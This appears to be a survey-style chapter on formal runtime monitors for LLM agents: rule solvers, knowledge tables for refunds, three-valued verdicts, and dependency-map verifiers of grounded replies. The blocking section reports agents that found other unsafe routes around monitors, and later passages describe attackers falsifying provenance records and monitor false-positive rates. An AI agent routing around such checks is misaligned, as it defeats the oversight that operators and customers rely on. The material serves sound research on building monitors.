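*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a tool typical of this work. One of its rules says that an agent may open an order only after identifying the customer, and only if the order belongs to that customer. A solver checks each call the network proposes, and the network has to try again if the call breaks a rule. With Agent-C, compliance with the rules on customer-service tasks rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Both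 networks also completed slightly more tasks within the rules.

Blocking bad calls does not always work well. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues report a study in which monitors blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Writing the rules is also difficult. On one benchmark, language models translating plain language into a formal planning language preserved the meaning in only 24.8% to 34.2% of cases. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most such findings as very low, since each rests on one or two studies.

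### A refund that requires knowledge

Barke and Murali's main example is an agent that handles returns. It looks up order 4821 and finds that the customer has not yet sent the item back, but tries to issue a refund anyway. A monitor keeps a table of established facts, which records that the customer has logged in, the order exists and the return status is "not shipped". The tool issue_refund requires the status "received", so the monitor blocks the call, and the agent asks for confirmation of the return instead.

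The rule behind this is a requirement to act only on knowledge:

> AG(issue_refund → K_M received)

Here M is the monitor, its local state is the table, and "received" means that the item has reached the warehouse at some point. Suppose the monitor enters "received" only when the warehouse's system reports it, and that system reports only items that have arrived. Leaving out all other facts, there are three reachable states:

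| State | Item | Entry in the table | K_M received | Refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | not received | none | false | blocked |
| s2 | received | none | false | blocked |
| s3 | received | "received" | true | allowed |

The system is in s2 when the item has arrived but the agent has not looked it up since. The requirement holds because the monitor allows a refund only in s3. The engineer can model the network as able to request any tool at any moment. This over-approximates what any real network would do, so the proof still holds after an upgrade to a different network. The proof requires every way of paying a customer to go through the monitor. If the agent can also issue store credit, that tool needs the same rule.

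The table is also an abstract local state for the agent, representing all the contexts that produce it. The agent's context contains the tool responses from which the monitor built the table, so anything that follows from the table also follows from the context. The agent therefore knows that the item has arrived whenever it issues a refund. This reasoning fails if the software deletes old messages from the context to save space, since the table may then contain facts that the agent no longer has.

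As with any merging, the monitor can underestimate what the agent knows. A warehouse worker may have confirmed the delivery in a message that the table does not record, and the monitor would then block a justified refund. For the same reason, an engineer cannot use the table to show that the agent doesn't know something. A card number missing from the table may still be in the conversation.

In practice, recordings of an agent's runs can contain too little information for useful checks. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs through an existing temporal-logic monitor, using rules such as "delete something only if someone has approved it". The recordings rarely included approvals, so the monitor could rarely confirm that an action had been approved, and it flagged risky actions whether or not they were legitimate.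 In one collection, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. For banking tasks, where harmless runs often involve payments, the figures were 97.4% and 79.2%.

### When an established fact is only a belief

In s3, the monitor knows that the item has arrived because the item has arrived in every reachable state with the entry "received". If s4, where the entry is "received" but the item is missing, becomes reachable, the monitor no longer knows this in s3, even though the entry there is correct. If it still allows refunds in s3, it violates the requirement.

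An untrustworthy source is enough to put the system in s4, for example when a customer falsely says the item has arrived and the monitor accepts it. Barke and Murali therefore want monitors to record where each fact came from. Kekatos and colleagues found that attackers can sometimes falsify that record too, but that tying each value to the lookup that produced it fixed the weakness they tested.

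Facts can also go out of date. "The warehouse has the item" stops being true if the warehouse sends the item back, although "the item has arrived at some point" stays true. Barke and Murali give the example of an assistant that checks somebody's calendar early in a conversation and schedules a meeting much later. They suggest that the monitor record when it received each fact and request a fresh check before the agent acts. Kamath and colleagues' tool can query the shop's current records when the agent proposes a call, for instance to check that a refund goes to the original payment method. The records could still change between the query and the refund unless the database handles both in one step.

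Some facts depend on judgement, such as whether an item is damaged. If the shop refunds only undamaged items, a language model might decide this from a photo. *RVLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system for text. An expert writes logical rules with predicates described in plain language, a language model judges each predicate true, false or unknown, and a program draws the conclusions. The system caught nearly all the errors in 100 comparisons of numbers, but only 52.2% of the wrong solutions to inequalities, where its set of rules was incomplete.

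The judge of the photos can be wrong, so the monitor never knows that an item is undamaged, but it can still meet a requirement about probability. Suppose the judge accepts 98% of undamaged items and 5% of damaged ones, and 10% of returns are damaged. Then about 0.6% of accepted items are damaged, so the monitor can be more than 99% sure that an accepted item is undamaged. If fraud raises the share of damaged returns to half, about 5% of accepted items are damaged, even though the judge's error rates haven't changed.

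Even when s4 is reachable, the monitor still guarantees the weaker property that the agent issues a refund only if the table entry is "received". In effect, the table is then a belief base, and the agent acts only on what follows from the sentences stored there, whether or not they are true. To show that the agent acts on knowledge, the engineer also has to show that the entries are correct and up to date. This depends on the warehouse and its database, so improving the language model would not establish it.

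### What a monitor can conclude from one run

A monitor sees only the beginning of one run, which is not enough to determine what it knows. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* deal with this by giving the monitor a model of the system. The monitor knows φ if φ is true of every run in the model that fits what it has observed. To test a requirement φ, it gives one of three verdicts:

- "True" if it knows that the run satisfies φ.
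- "False" if it knows that the run violates φ.
- "?" in all other cases.

In one example, a system repeats a neutral signal until either an all-clear or an error occurs, then repeats the neutral signal forever. The requirement is that no error ever occurs. The monitor outputs "?" while it has received only neutral signals, "false" after an error and "true" after an all-clear. It can output "true" only because the model rules out an error after an all-clear. Without the model, it would have to keep outputting "?" until an error occurred.

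An engineer who monitors a language model can use a cautious model of the system, in which the network may request any tool at any time. This may add runs that the real system never produces. As with merging, the extra runs can turn a definite verdict into "?" but cannot make it wrong. A verdict can be wrong if the model leaves out real runs. For example, in Anthropic's security tests, a monitor whose model included no internet connection would have wrongly reported that every target was simulated.

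The cautious choice slows the agent down, because software that requires the agent to know something before acting has to block the action on "?" as well as on "false". The more runs the model allows, the more often the agent has to stop and look something up.

Engineers can also check in advance whether a monitor will detect errors it cannot see directly. The notes express this requirement as G(error → F K_a P error), which means that it is always true (G) that if an error occurs, monitor a will eventually (F) know (K_a) that one occurred at some point in the past (P). The requirement holds if every error leads to a visible signal two steps later. It also holds if the signal always comes but can take arbitrarily long, though engineers then can't guarantee an alarm within a fixed time. It fails if runs with and without the error look the same to the monitor. For example, a monitor that sees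 only tool calls will never detect that a network misread a document if the network would have made the same calls after reading it correctly.

### Checking what a reply rests on

Long conversations often contain claims that somebody later withdraws, and a language model may keep relying on them. A verifier built by He and colleagues addresses this problem. A language model called the Interpreter reads each message and classifies it as one or more of eight operations, such as making an observation, proposing a hypothesis or revising an earlier claim. A conventional program then updates a *dependency map*, which records what each claim depends on and whether it still stands.

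A reply is *grounded* if its claim and everything that claim rests on, directly or indirectly, still stand. Suppose "a refund is due" rests on "the item has arrived", which rests on a scan at the warehouse. If the warehouse withdraws the scan, the verifier flags a reply that promises the refund, even if nobody has mentioned the refund since. The check takes time proportional to the size of the map and needs no language model, provided the reply has already been matched to a recorded claim.

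He and colleagues prove that the check gives the right answer for the map it is given, but the map can be wrong if the Interpreter misreads a message. The check can also be too strict. If the map records a claim as resting on two reasons, the claim loses its grounding when either reason fails, even if the other would be enough.

Their main experiments test whether the map helps language models answer questions, not how often the verifier catches an ungrounded reply. They compare the map with ordinary retrieval, which searches the conversation for relevant passages and may return outdated facts alongside current ones. The ranges cover five networks, the strongest of which was GPT-4o, now long outdated.

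| Test | Retrieval | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Current value of a fact that may have changed | 46–95% | 94–98% |
| Questions that combine several such facts | 4–13% | 64–74% |
| Long conversations, no relevant claim revised (average score out of 1) | 0.353 | 0.347 |
| Long conversations, a relevant claim revised (average score out of 1) | 0.202 | 0.249 |

The map therefore helps where something has changed and makes little difference elsewhere. In the tests of changing facts, the verifier received the updates in a structured form. Accuracy was almost the same when the Interpreter extracted them from the text, at least on the shorter texts that He and colleagues tested. More natural conversation is harder for the Interpreter. In a scripted discussion between three engineers, the Interpreter with the best overall score labelled 63% of the messages entirely correctly. For the four messages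 that changed the status of a claim or introduced a new idea, the figure was only 30%.

The verifier partly implements the rule about contradicted beliefs that Barke and Murali labelled speculation. But it applies the rule only to the network's statements, so a withdrawn claim may still influence the network's actions. The verifier also cannot check whether a claim is true. It continues to accept a false observation that nobody has challenged, so a grounded reply is at best a justified belief.

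### Does one agent know that the other has the plan?

None of these systems checks what one language-model agent knows about another's knowledge. The verifier by He and colleagues comes closest because it maintains an epistemic model of several agents, which they tried on the muddy children puzzle, but its test for grounded replies uses only the dependency map. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes a tool that checks the messages agents exchange in negotiations as they arrive, but does not explore all the states the system could reach. The researchers knew of no earlier work that used formal verification to test whether language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol.

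Barke and Murali's rule about shared plans could nevertheless be checked if each agent's context counts as its local state. Suppose a planner, P, sends a plan to an executor, E. If E replies "understood", P still doesn't know that E has the plan, because a network can write this after receiving only half of the message. The surrounding software can instead insert the plan into E's context, marked as P's, and put a receipt into P's context only after doing so. As in the bit-transmission problem, P then knows that E knows the plan. E also knows that P knows the plan, as long as the software keeps it in P's context.

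This satisfies the rule once P has the receipt, but E cannot yet follow the rule safely. E may commit only if P knows that E has the plan. By Moses's principle, E must know that P knows this, so E needs a notice that the receipt has arrived. If both agents must commit at the same moment, they need common knowledge, which no number of notices can provide if messages can get lost.

The software must also keep the plan in E's context for as long as either agent relies on it. If the software removes old messages to make room, P may still have the receipt after E has lost the plan, and P then no longer knows that E knows the plan.
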